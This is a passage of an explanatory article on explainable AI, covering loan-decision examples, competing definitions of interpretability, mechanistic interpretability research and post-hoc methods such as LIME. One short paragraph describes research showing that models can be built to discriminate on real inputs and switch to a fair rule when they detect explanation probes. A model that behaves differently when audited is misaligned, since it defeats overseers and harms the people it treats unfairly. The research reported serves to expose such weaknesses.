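# Explainability in AI: When a Model's Behaviour Counts as Explainable and When Its Main Factors Are Enough

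## What is being explained, and to whom

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to help people understand why AI systems produce the results they do. It grew out of a change in how programmers build these systems. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written by hand, and its users could ask which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most AI systems are now built with machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers until the program's results fit a large set of examples. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that although developers choose the general design and the examples, they do not typically choose the final values of these numbers, and so do not wholly determine how the program solves its problem. The program may work well even if nobody, including its developers,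 can follow how it works.

A request to "explain the AI" leaves open who the explanation is for and what it should cover, which could be a single result, a pattern across thousands of results, or the system's internal workings. A small example shows how much depends on both the audience and what is being explained.

### A loan rule

Suppose a bank approves small loans by one rule: the applicant must have a steady income AND (low debt OR no missed payments). Each of the three tests has a yes-or-no answer, so there are only eight possible combinations of answers.

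| Steady income | Low debt | No missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

A woman applies for a loan and fails all three tests: her income varies from month to month, her debt is high and she has missed payments. She belongs in the last row, and the bank refuses her. Her case is the example from here on.

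The rule is a *model*, a program that turns inputs into an output such as a score, a decision or a text. Models are usually learned from data, but someone at the bank could have written this one by hand. Its *inputs* are the three yes-or-no values, and its *output* is the approval or refusal. Real credit models often return a number instead. In Zednik's example, a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone might output 0.794, which a bank employee can use only if they know it stands for a fairly high risk.

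An earlier step has to turn a year of bank statements into a yes or no for "income not steady", since applicants don't enter that on the form themselves. In a March 2025 draft on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC note that what a user enters may differ from what a model receives, because several layers of processing can lie between them (ISO/IEC, 2025). If the earlier step misreads a seasonal worker's statements, the rule will work as designed but on a false input.

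A *factor* is a property of the input that the model uses and that can affect its output. The form includes the applicant's name, but the rule does not use it, so the name is not a factor. Debt is a factor of the model because it decides the result for any applicant with a steady income and some missed payments, even though it makes no difference for applicants without a steady income.

A model's factors are easy to name when every input already means something to a person. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) distinguishes inputs of this kind, such as annual income or a postal code, from inputs like the pixels of an image, which mean nothing individually. For a model that sorts photographs, someone therefore has to work out what the factors are.

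*Behaviour* is what an observer can see of a model's decisions. The ISO/IEC draft includes single decisions, relationships among several decisions, and statistical properties of all the system's decisions, including future ones. The refusal of this one woman is behaviour. So is the fact that two applicants who differ only in their debt sometimes get different answers, and so would be a high refusal rate among seasonal workers. An explanation of one output is *local*, and an explanation of how the model behaves in general is *global*. "The bank refused her because her income is not steady" is a local explanation. The rule, written out in full, is a complete global explanation, which is rarely possible with a larger model.

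Suppose the bank replaces the rule with a neural network, a learned model with millions of internal numbers (its parameters), and the network gives the same answer in all eight rows. Everything true of the rule's behaviour is then true of the network's, so an unsteady income still guarantees a refusal. But nobody could work out the rule by reading the parameters. The network is an *opaque model*, meaning that a person cannot follow its workings even with full access to them.

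People use "black box" for two different problems, which the ISO/IEC draft defines separately. A "closed box" is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs, and an "opaque box" is one whose structure does not contain its criteria in an intelligible form. A note adds that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible. If a company published such a network, the system would no longer be a closed box, but it would still be an opaque one.

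### Four people ask why

Zednik uses "opaque" in a wider sense, taken from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that would explain it. Even the loan rule is then opaque to an applicant whom the bank has told nothing, although she could understand it in a minute. This wider sense is less useful for sorting models, but it raises the right question about people, which is what each of them needs to know to do what they have to do. Zednik takes a list of roles from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues and applies it to the staff and customers around a loan model. Four of those people would have questions about the refusal.

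The applicant asks why the bank turned her down. She wants to know which facts about her counted and, very likely, what she can do about them. *Information That Matters* (2024) gives some evidence about what people in her position ask. Its participants wanted to know which features a system uses, how it weighs a given feature and why its designers included that feature. These questions matched ones in an existing question bank whose entries on features came from people with technical knowledge, so specialists are not the only people who want to know about factors. Participants also asked what the system would cost, and eight asked about privacy or the misuse of data, which a list of factors would not answer.

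A useful reply to the refused applicant is that she needs a steady income and either low debt or a clean payment record. The shorter reply, that her income is not steady, is true, and an unsteady income is enough by itself for the bank to refuse her. But if she acted on that reply by finding a salaried job, and applied again with the same debt and payment record, the bank would still refuse her.

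The loan officer has to act on the output, and asks why in order to decide whether to rely on it. That depends on whether the right data went in and whether the refusal points to a real risk that this person will not repay. Zednik splits the job between a teller, who must know what to enter and what comes out (down to the format of a date of birth), and a back-office employee, who must read the result as a sign of risk. In a small bank one person might do both. An officer who knows the rule can see that no single mistaken input could have produced this refusal, because the answer would still be no if any one of the three values were corrected. This is reassuring for the officer, but it also means that the applicant cannot get the loan by putting one thing right.

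The auditor cares less about this woman than about everybody who has applied. The auditor asks "why" to find out whether the bank has legitimate grounds for refusing people in this way. Zednik's example is an examiner who must find out whether a loan model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of high risk. The loan rule does not use place of birth, but it might still refuse self-employed people far more often than salaried ones, and a single letter of refusal, however honest, could not reveal that. The auditor therefore needs both a global explanation and records. *HADA* (2025), a design for managing the AI tools behind a bank's loan decisions, gives the customer an explanation in ordinary language and gives the audit manager read-only access to the full decision path, the model version and the feature values for any individual decision.

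The developer asks how the program produced the refusal, usually to fix or improve something. Even the loan rule can be programmed in more than one way. One program might test income first and, if that test fails, stop without reading the debt. Another might run all three tests and then combine the results. The table above fits both programs, so a developer looking for a fault in the debt test would have to read the code.

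The developer can also ask why a learned model turned out as it did. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) uses the example of Nora, a rejected job applicant, to set out five clusters of questions that someone could ask about her rejection. Some concern the model's training, such as what would have happened if the training data had been different or had used other criteria for predicting a successful applicant. Most design work up to then had focused on two of the five clusters, mainly by explaining individual cases in terms of their input features. Such explanations are roughly what the refused borrower wants, but they are much less useful to an auditor.

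Other papers divide the audience differently. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) lists developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and allows that one person can belong to several groups. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) includes managers, who use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers and clients. A manager with that purpose may want something different from an explanation than a customer who has been refused. However the audience is divided, a correct answer for one person can be useless to another, so nobody can judge an explanation without knowing whose question it was meant to answer.

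Zednik also concludes that several of these people do not need the black box opened. The applicant, the officer and the auditor need the system's results explained in terms of things outside it, such as an income, a debt or a likelihood of repayment. The developer has the greatest need to see inside the system.

### Two words without an agreed use

Many authors try to use the words "interpretability" and "explainability" to mark something like this difference between the inside of a model and an account of its results, but they have not agreed on how. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds that some authors explicitly distinguish the two terms, while others use them interchangeably or treat the distinction as secondary. Zhong also finds that the differences often rest on a discipline's intuitions, not a shared theory.

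People who work with these methods also disagree about what the words mean. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 specialists from companies and universities to define "explainability" and "interpretability". Seven said the words were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, whatever goes on inside, and ten connected interpretability with understanding the model itself. Even those who treated the words as synonyms tended to see "explainability" as the broader one. The researchers approached 94 experts to get these 15, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each usage is in the field, but they do show that the confusion extends to specialists.

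Leblanc clearly distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the capacity of a given person to understand a model's decision process by considering the model alone. Explainability refers to the methods for creating explanations, which present information about the decision process that would otherwise stay hidden. The loan rule is interpretable as it stands. The network that gives the same eight answers is not, so understanding it requires explainability methods. Many authors likewise reserve "explainability" for after-the-fact accounts, but Leblanc concedes that others often use "interpretability" for the same thing.

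The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses these terms differently in its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its designed purpose. According to the chapter, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

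NIST uses the two terms in nearly the opposite way from Leblanc. It places a model's inner workings under explainability, while Leblanc places them under interpretability. NIST's interpretability covers the applicant's question about her refusal, which most of the people interviewed would probably have called a matter of explainability. A bank that promised "explainability" would have to explain the mechanism on NIST's reading, but on the other reading it would have to give the applicant the reasons for her refusal.

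NIST's wording may change, because NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework on 9 December 2026, with comments open until 8 February. The trade journalist gHale (2026) reports in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* that the draft keeps the overall structure.

Whether the exact meaning of these terms matters depends on what someone is using them for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for the computer analysis of tissue samples, lists some cases where it does: when developers have to document their validation evidence, when researchers compare methods across studies, and when a clinical or regulatory reviewer asks what a claim about a model means. In each case, two parties could agree on a sentence and mean different things by it.

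ISO and IEC published the final version of their technical specification TS 6254 in September 2025. In its introduction, ISO/IEC (2025) admit to "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. They use "explainability" as an umbrella term, without ruling on which usage is right, so that the guidance will serve people who face legal requirements, whichever term those requirements use. They define a system as explainable if "a given human audience" can understand why it behaves as it does. Because the definition depends on the audience, a system's refusal of an application can be explainable to the developer but not to the applicant.

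*Explainability*, in the broad sense used from here on, is the property of a system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. *Interpretability* is narrower. It is the degree to which a person can directly understand how a model works inside. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account produced by analysing a model after it was built, and many authors mean this when they write "explainability".

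## Interpretability: understanding how a model works inside

Defining interpretability as direct understanding of a model's workings does not specify what a person must be able to do. Someone might be able to calculate a model's output without knowing what any of its inputs stand for, or know exactly how a bank trained its model without being able to predict a single decision. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated these kinds of understanding. At the time, researchers often claimed that one type of model was more interpretable than another without defining the word, and Lipton argued that such claims are meaningful only if researchers define it.

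### Three senses of understanding a model

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the model as a whole, taking an input and the model's parameters and doing every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that produced the model. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) will settle on a single solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for neural networks, whose training procedures worked well in practice for reasons people did not understand.

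Researchers can test the first two senses on people. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula would behave if one of its variables changed within a given range. There was no standard way to measure either, so two papers could both report that people can simulate a model even though their participants did quite different tasks.

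Later writers have often changed the third sense. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) both apply it to how a finished model turns an input into an output, and the 2026 paper requires that process to be fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, this requirement would cover any neural network with published parameters, because anyone could check each multiplication. The ISO/IEC draft is stricter and still counts such a network as an opaque box. Under the draft, a model has "intrinsic interpretability" only if people can both inspect and understand the criteria and decision process in its structure or content.

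### Three hard cases

The loan rule easily meets the first two criteria. Anyone can apply it in their head with at most three checks, and "steady income" means something on its own. If someone at the bank wrote the rule by hand, there was no learning procedure to understand. If a program learned it from old repayment records, a customer could still read and apply it without knowing how the program worked.

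A *decision tree* is a model that reaches its output through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. The loan rule written this way has four endpoints. Suppose the bank replaces it with a tree that has a thousand. If the tree is evenly balanced, each applicant goes through only about ten yes-or-no questions, since ten such questions can separate 1,024 cases. A loan officer could follow that path in a minute and tell the applicant exactly why the bank refused her. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank would ever refuse someone with a steady income and low debt has a much harder job, which is to check every branch that such a person could reach, and there might be hundreds.

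Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two forms, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output. A person can work out any one decision of a large decision tree but cannot hold the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* deals with this problem by limiting the depth of its trees, and also tests a method that searches for the smallest tree that performs well enough. Without such limits, the type of model is little guarantee of transparency. Lipton argues that a deep tree, or a linear model with very many inputs, could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

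Small models can also be hard to understand. Suppose the bank buys the formula score = 3*a* − 2*b* + *c* from a supplier and approves any applicant who scores above 4. The supplier provides the three values for each applicant but keeps their meaning secret. An applicant with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3 scores 2, so the bank refuses her. Anyone can do the sum and see that raising *b* by one lowers the score by two, but nobody at the bank can tell her whether *b* is her debt or her age. People can simulate this formula but cannot decompose it, because Lipton requires every input to have a meaning of its own. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. The formula is a counterexample, at least if simulating a model means only working out its output.

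Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, and the processing can leave inputs that mean little to anyone. Even when the inputs are clearly named, the weights can mislead. In a formula that predicts flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. People at high risk have more reason to get vaccinated, so if the formula leaves out these risk factors, vaccination can look like a sign of higher risk. A weight for debt in a loan formula could mislead in the same way. This matters for real lending because FICO, an American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, which also relies on a weighted sum.

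### How researchers look inside a neural network

A large neural network fails in all three senses. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, a network that predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model was tiny by current standards, with about 67 million parameters, but a person doing one multiplication a second nonstop would still need more than two years to use each parameter once. Knowing how to train such a network also doesn't reveal what it has learned. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares training one to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed a plant without knowing how it works.

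*Mechanistic interpretability* is research into what the parts of a trained network do and how they produce its behaviour. Many recent papers build on a method that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

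Researchers first look for parts of the network that have a recognisable meaning. Individual artificial neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the output of the original's neurons. The second network has far more units, called *features*, and its training penalises it for using many of them at once. Features are patterns inside the network, unlike factors, which are properties of the input. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read passages of text that activate it and give it a label, such as "Texas". The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

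The researchers then link the features into *circuits*, the chains of features the network uses to produce an output. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. People then group related features by hand.

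Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce the answer. The Dallas features also contributed to the answer more directly, bypassing the Texas features.

All of this describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original network. The researchers tested it by *intervention*, which means changing the activity of some features in the original network and observing the effect. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised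 a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state should have made no difference.

Interventions do not always have the expected effect. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separate routes seem real, but the explanation of the last-digit route is incomplete.

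Other methods read a network's internal states without training an imitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a recent one, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It shows only single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to spell may be hard to recognise. It works best in a network's middle layers, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 run from about 38% to 92% of the way through.

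### How much these accounts cover

Researchers measure coverage in several ways, with very different results. One demanding test is to run the imitation with no help from the original. Ameisen and colleagues' largest imitation of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, which would probably have been easier to match. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a narrow set of task prompts, which is weak evidence of how the imitation would do on ordinary text.

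For a single prompt, researchers can make the match exact by adding corrections called *error nodes*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these absorb whatever the imitation fails to capture. Nobody can interpret an error node, so it matters how much of the answer depends on them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that measure this. The *completeness score* measures how much of the influence on each step in the graph, taken separately, comes from anything other than error nodes. The *replacement score* measures how much of the influence travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. The replacement score is usually much lower because the share lost to error nodes compounds with each step. If 90% of the influence on every step comes from elsewhere, only about 59% (0.9⁵) gets through a chain of five steps without passing through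 an error node.

One example graph from Ameisen and colleagues (2025) has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for making such graphs, reaches about 0.95 and 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from November 2026, reports averages of 0.902 and 0.617 over 100 prompts. These scores do not establish a trend, because the 2025 scores describe a single graph and the papers do not all study the same models.

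A high score also does not show that anyone has understood the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that an imitation should explain behaviour by itself, and that changing it should have the same effects as changing the original. The 2025 imitation only partly met the second requirement. One layer after a change, the effects in the two networks were fairly similar, but the differences grew over later layers.

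Some failures arose because the 2025 graphs did not explain the network's *attention*, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to option B but did not show how the network had picked out 1945 as correct. A later article in Anthropic's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, extended the graphs to attention, but left many questions about it open. Despite the original method's scores, Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

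Bushnaq and colleagues split the network's own parameters into simple parts instead of building an imitation of it. Their 67-million-parameter model yielded about 10,000 active parts, of which only 205 on average mattered at any one position in a text. With all the parts switched on, the rebuilt model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the parts marked as important, this fell to between 8% and 12%. That is poor, but few papers report this measure, and an earlier method scored 10% after replacing just one layer of GPT-4. The rebuilt model also broke down when an adversarial search chose which supposedly unimportant parts to remove, although the researchers doubt that a good account must survive every such attack.

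The fullest accounts come from networks that researchers designed to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on computer code while forcing most of their parameters to be zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. One of these models closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark using a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections, which the researchers could describe completely. Circuits could still do their tasks when the researchers froze everything outside them at average values, and performance collapsed when only the circuits were removed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports similar results for a model trained on children's stories. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the full model's behaviour, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

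Each of those circuits covers one narrow task, and Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time interpreting each of the three they studied closely. They had not found a way to scale such models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reports that explaining what the parts of a circuit do also takes a lot of human work in ordinary networks, although programs have become much better at locating circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues had AI agents explain the parts of 84 test circuits and got useful explanations, but none of the four language models they tried was best throughout.

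### Does partial understanding count?

None of these figures measures how much of a large commercial model's behaviour people understand, and researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding. Gao and colleagues say that their ultimate goal is to understand a model's computations fully. Barez and colleagues call research with this aim "ambitious", and contrast it with "pragmatic" research, which uses whatever understanding is available for practical tasks such as making a model safer. By the ambitious standard, a partly understood network is not yet interpretable, because nobody can run it in their head and most of its parts have no known meaning.

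The best argument for counting partial understanding is that it can let people make predictions they otherwise could not. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this by asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs and comparing those who have seen an explanation with those who have not. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction about one of their models, which tracked lists inside other lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability, so understanding one small circuit had exposed a fault in other models too.

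The argument against relying on the main factors alone is that the unexplained remainder may hold what people need to know. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for malicious software that was disguised with scrambled capital letters and spelling. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The imitation probably did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text, but past behaviour is also the poorest guide when inputs are strange. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

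How much this matters depends on the claim someone wants to make, because it takes much less understanding of a network to show that it does something than to show that it doesn't. Suppose the bank's network takes a hundred inputs, and researchers find features that respond to an unsteady income and push the result towards refusal. If suppressing those features turns refusals into approvals, the bank has good evidence that its network uses income. But the auditor wants to know whether the network treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. Finding a circuit that does this and confirming it by intervention would answer the question, but failing to find one would not, because the circuit could be in a part of the network that nobody has traced.

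If interpretability is a matter of degree, a partial account increases it for the questions the account can answer. It does not make the network intrinsically interpretable in the ISO/IEC sense, because the parameters are as unintelligible as before. The ISO/IEC draft would class the account as a post-hoc explanation, since researchers produced it by analysing the trained network. Lipton had already warned that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, because some methods applied after training also try to establish what a model's parameters do. An attribution graph describes the inside of the network, but anyone who relies on it must also rely on the method that produced it.

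## Post-hoc explanation and the argument against relying on it

Unlike attribution graphs, most post-hoc explanations come from methods that only compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Such an explanation can sound right, and even be true, but have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision.

### True reasons that played no part

ISO/IEC distinguish two things people might mean by a reason. A *rationale* is the information on which a system based its decision, so giving the rationale for a refusal means naming something that affected the decision process. A *justification* is information "sufficient to choose a given decision", whether or not the system used it.

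Suppose the bank runs the version of the loan program that stops once the income test fails, and so refuses the applicant without reading her debt or payment record. The bank then tells her that it refused her because her debt is high and she has missed payments. Both facts are true and, under the rule, enough for a refusal whatever her income. They justify the decision, but its rationale was the failed income test.

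The difference matters more if the bank has something to hide. If its model refused anyone born abroad, the bank could still cite high debts and missed payments in its letters to the foreign-born applicants who had them. The facts in each letter would be correct, but no applicant could learn from them that place of birth had decided the case.

ISO/IEC count both rationales and justifications as explanations, provided that people can understand them. They also allow explanations for end users to prioritise comprehension and the user's control over the result above *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. So a system can count as explainable under their definition even if its explanations leave out what influenced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with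 plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since they doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful.

People also give justifications in place of rationales, often without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had influenced them when asked about it directly. In another experiment, memorising word pairs such as "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. When asked why, they tended to say that Tide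 was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, which may well have been true.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, object that position may have mattered only because shoppers looked from left to right and tended to favour the pair they had seen most recently. In that case, the shoppers were right to deny that position itself was their reason. This objection is harder to apply to the detergent result. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often infer their own reasons as an onlooker would, from general ideas about why people make choices. Someone who explains a model by watching its outputs is an onlooker, and a language model's own statement of its reasons raises a similar doubt.

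### How LIME explains a decision

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of the best-known post-hoc methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when the model's internals are hidden. It is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave quite simply on inputs similar to the one being explained.

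The method makes many altered copies of the input, for example by changing some of an applicant's answers or hiding patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model is usually a sum in which each factor is multiplied by a number, called its coefficient, and these coefficients are the explanation.

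In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model and π(*z*) is the weight of an altered copy *z*, which shrinks with its distance from the original input. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in that neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of factors in the sum.

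The loan rule is small enough to work through by hand. It has only eight possible inputs, so the copies can cover all of them. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, start from the refused applicant, and halve a copy's weight for every answer that differs from hers. Ignoring the complexity penalty, the best-fitting sum is approximately:

score = −0.15 + 0.56 × (steady income) + 0.22 × (low debt) + 0.22 × (no missed payments)

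Each test counts as 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If the bank approved everyone who scored above 0.5, this formula would give the right answer in all eight rows of the table. It also gives income the largest coefficient, which seems fair.

But the formula misdescribes the rule. It adds 0.22 to the score of any applicant with low debt, whereas under the rule low debt makes no difference to applicants who have no steady income, or who have a steady income and have never missed a payment. ISO/IEC use a separate term, *behavioural accuracy*, for how well a system's actual decisions match the outcomes an explanation leads to. The formula has perfect behavioural accuracy even though it is not perfectly faithful to the rule.

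Better sampling would not completely fix this. The program that stops at income and the program that runs all three tests give the same output for every possible input, so querying them alone cannot reveal whether either one read the applicant's debt.

The coefficients also depend on how large a neighbourhood the user chooses. If each changed answer cuts a copy's weight to a tenth instead of a half, the coefficients fall to about 0.17 for income and 0.08 for each of the others. Very close to this applicant, no factor seems to matter, because no single change would get her the loan. Neither neighbourhood is obviously right.

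LIME can still help people spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed some of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suggested it might be using snow. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

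Someone who controls a model can defeat explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which test the model on altered copies of an input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real inputs but switched to a rule that did not discriminate when an input looked like one of these copies.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If a convincing explanation may be unfaithful, researchers need a test other than whether it looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimum standard for *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. If a map depends on what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

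"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. The first replaces a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the answers, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

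Maps made from simple gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed the test because they changed as the researchers randomised the network. Maps from a method called Grad-CAM also passed. But guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps after the researchers had randomised the network's higher layers. These maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all, produces similar pictures.

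Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason for some of these failures. Many methods of this type lose almost all information about a network's later layers. Other researchers have questioned the tests themselves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could have produced some of the results. If only one region of an image contains anything useful, two very different networks might both depend on it, so a map that stays the same is not necessarily wrong. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative maps easily get high scores. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a method works, although a bad enough failure is still a reason to distrust it.

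A more practical test is whether explanations help people find faults they were not expecting. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on irrelevant signals in images. The explanation methods they tested did not reliably reveal these signals to people who did not already know what to look for, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background. Some methods also flagged an irrelevant signal that the network was not using. These results make the wolf experiment less reassuring, because snow is easy to see and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation.

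Tests on tabular data also have problems. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) present TICL³, a predictor that calculates each score as a weighted sum, so its coefficients are part of the calculation. They compared these coefficients with nine post-hoc explanations of the same predictor. In one comparison, they replaced factors with their average values, starting with those that most strongly supported the decision according to each explanation, and measured how consistently the predicted probability fell. On a measure where 1 is perfect, TICL³'s own coefficients scored 0.470 and LIME scored 0.449, but the post-hoc method REAL-X scored 0.534.

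It is odd for a post-hoc explanation to score higher than the coefficients the predictor actually uses. This may be partly because the measure favours simple models. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed one component of TICL³, its accuracy fell from 89.9% to 76.1% but its score on this test rose. The coefficients are also an incomplete explanation, because TICL³ recalculates them for each case, partly from similar past cases, and they do not show how a factor influenced the choice of those cases.

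LIME did better in another of their tests, which used artificial data where they knew which factors had generated each answer. Applied to an opaque model, it identified those factors more accurately than TICL³'s coefficients did on all four tasks, though only slightly on one. That is useful to a scientist looking for the causes of a disease, but it is weaker evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful to the model, because a model can predict well from factors that merely accompany the real causes.

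### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that, for important decisions, better explanation methods are the wrong goal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can understand in the first place. The argument has three premises:

1. Post-hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the models they explain.
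2. High-stakes decisions need faithful explanations.
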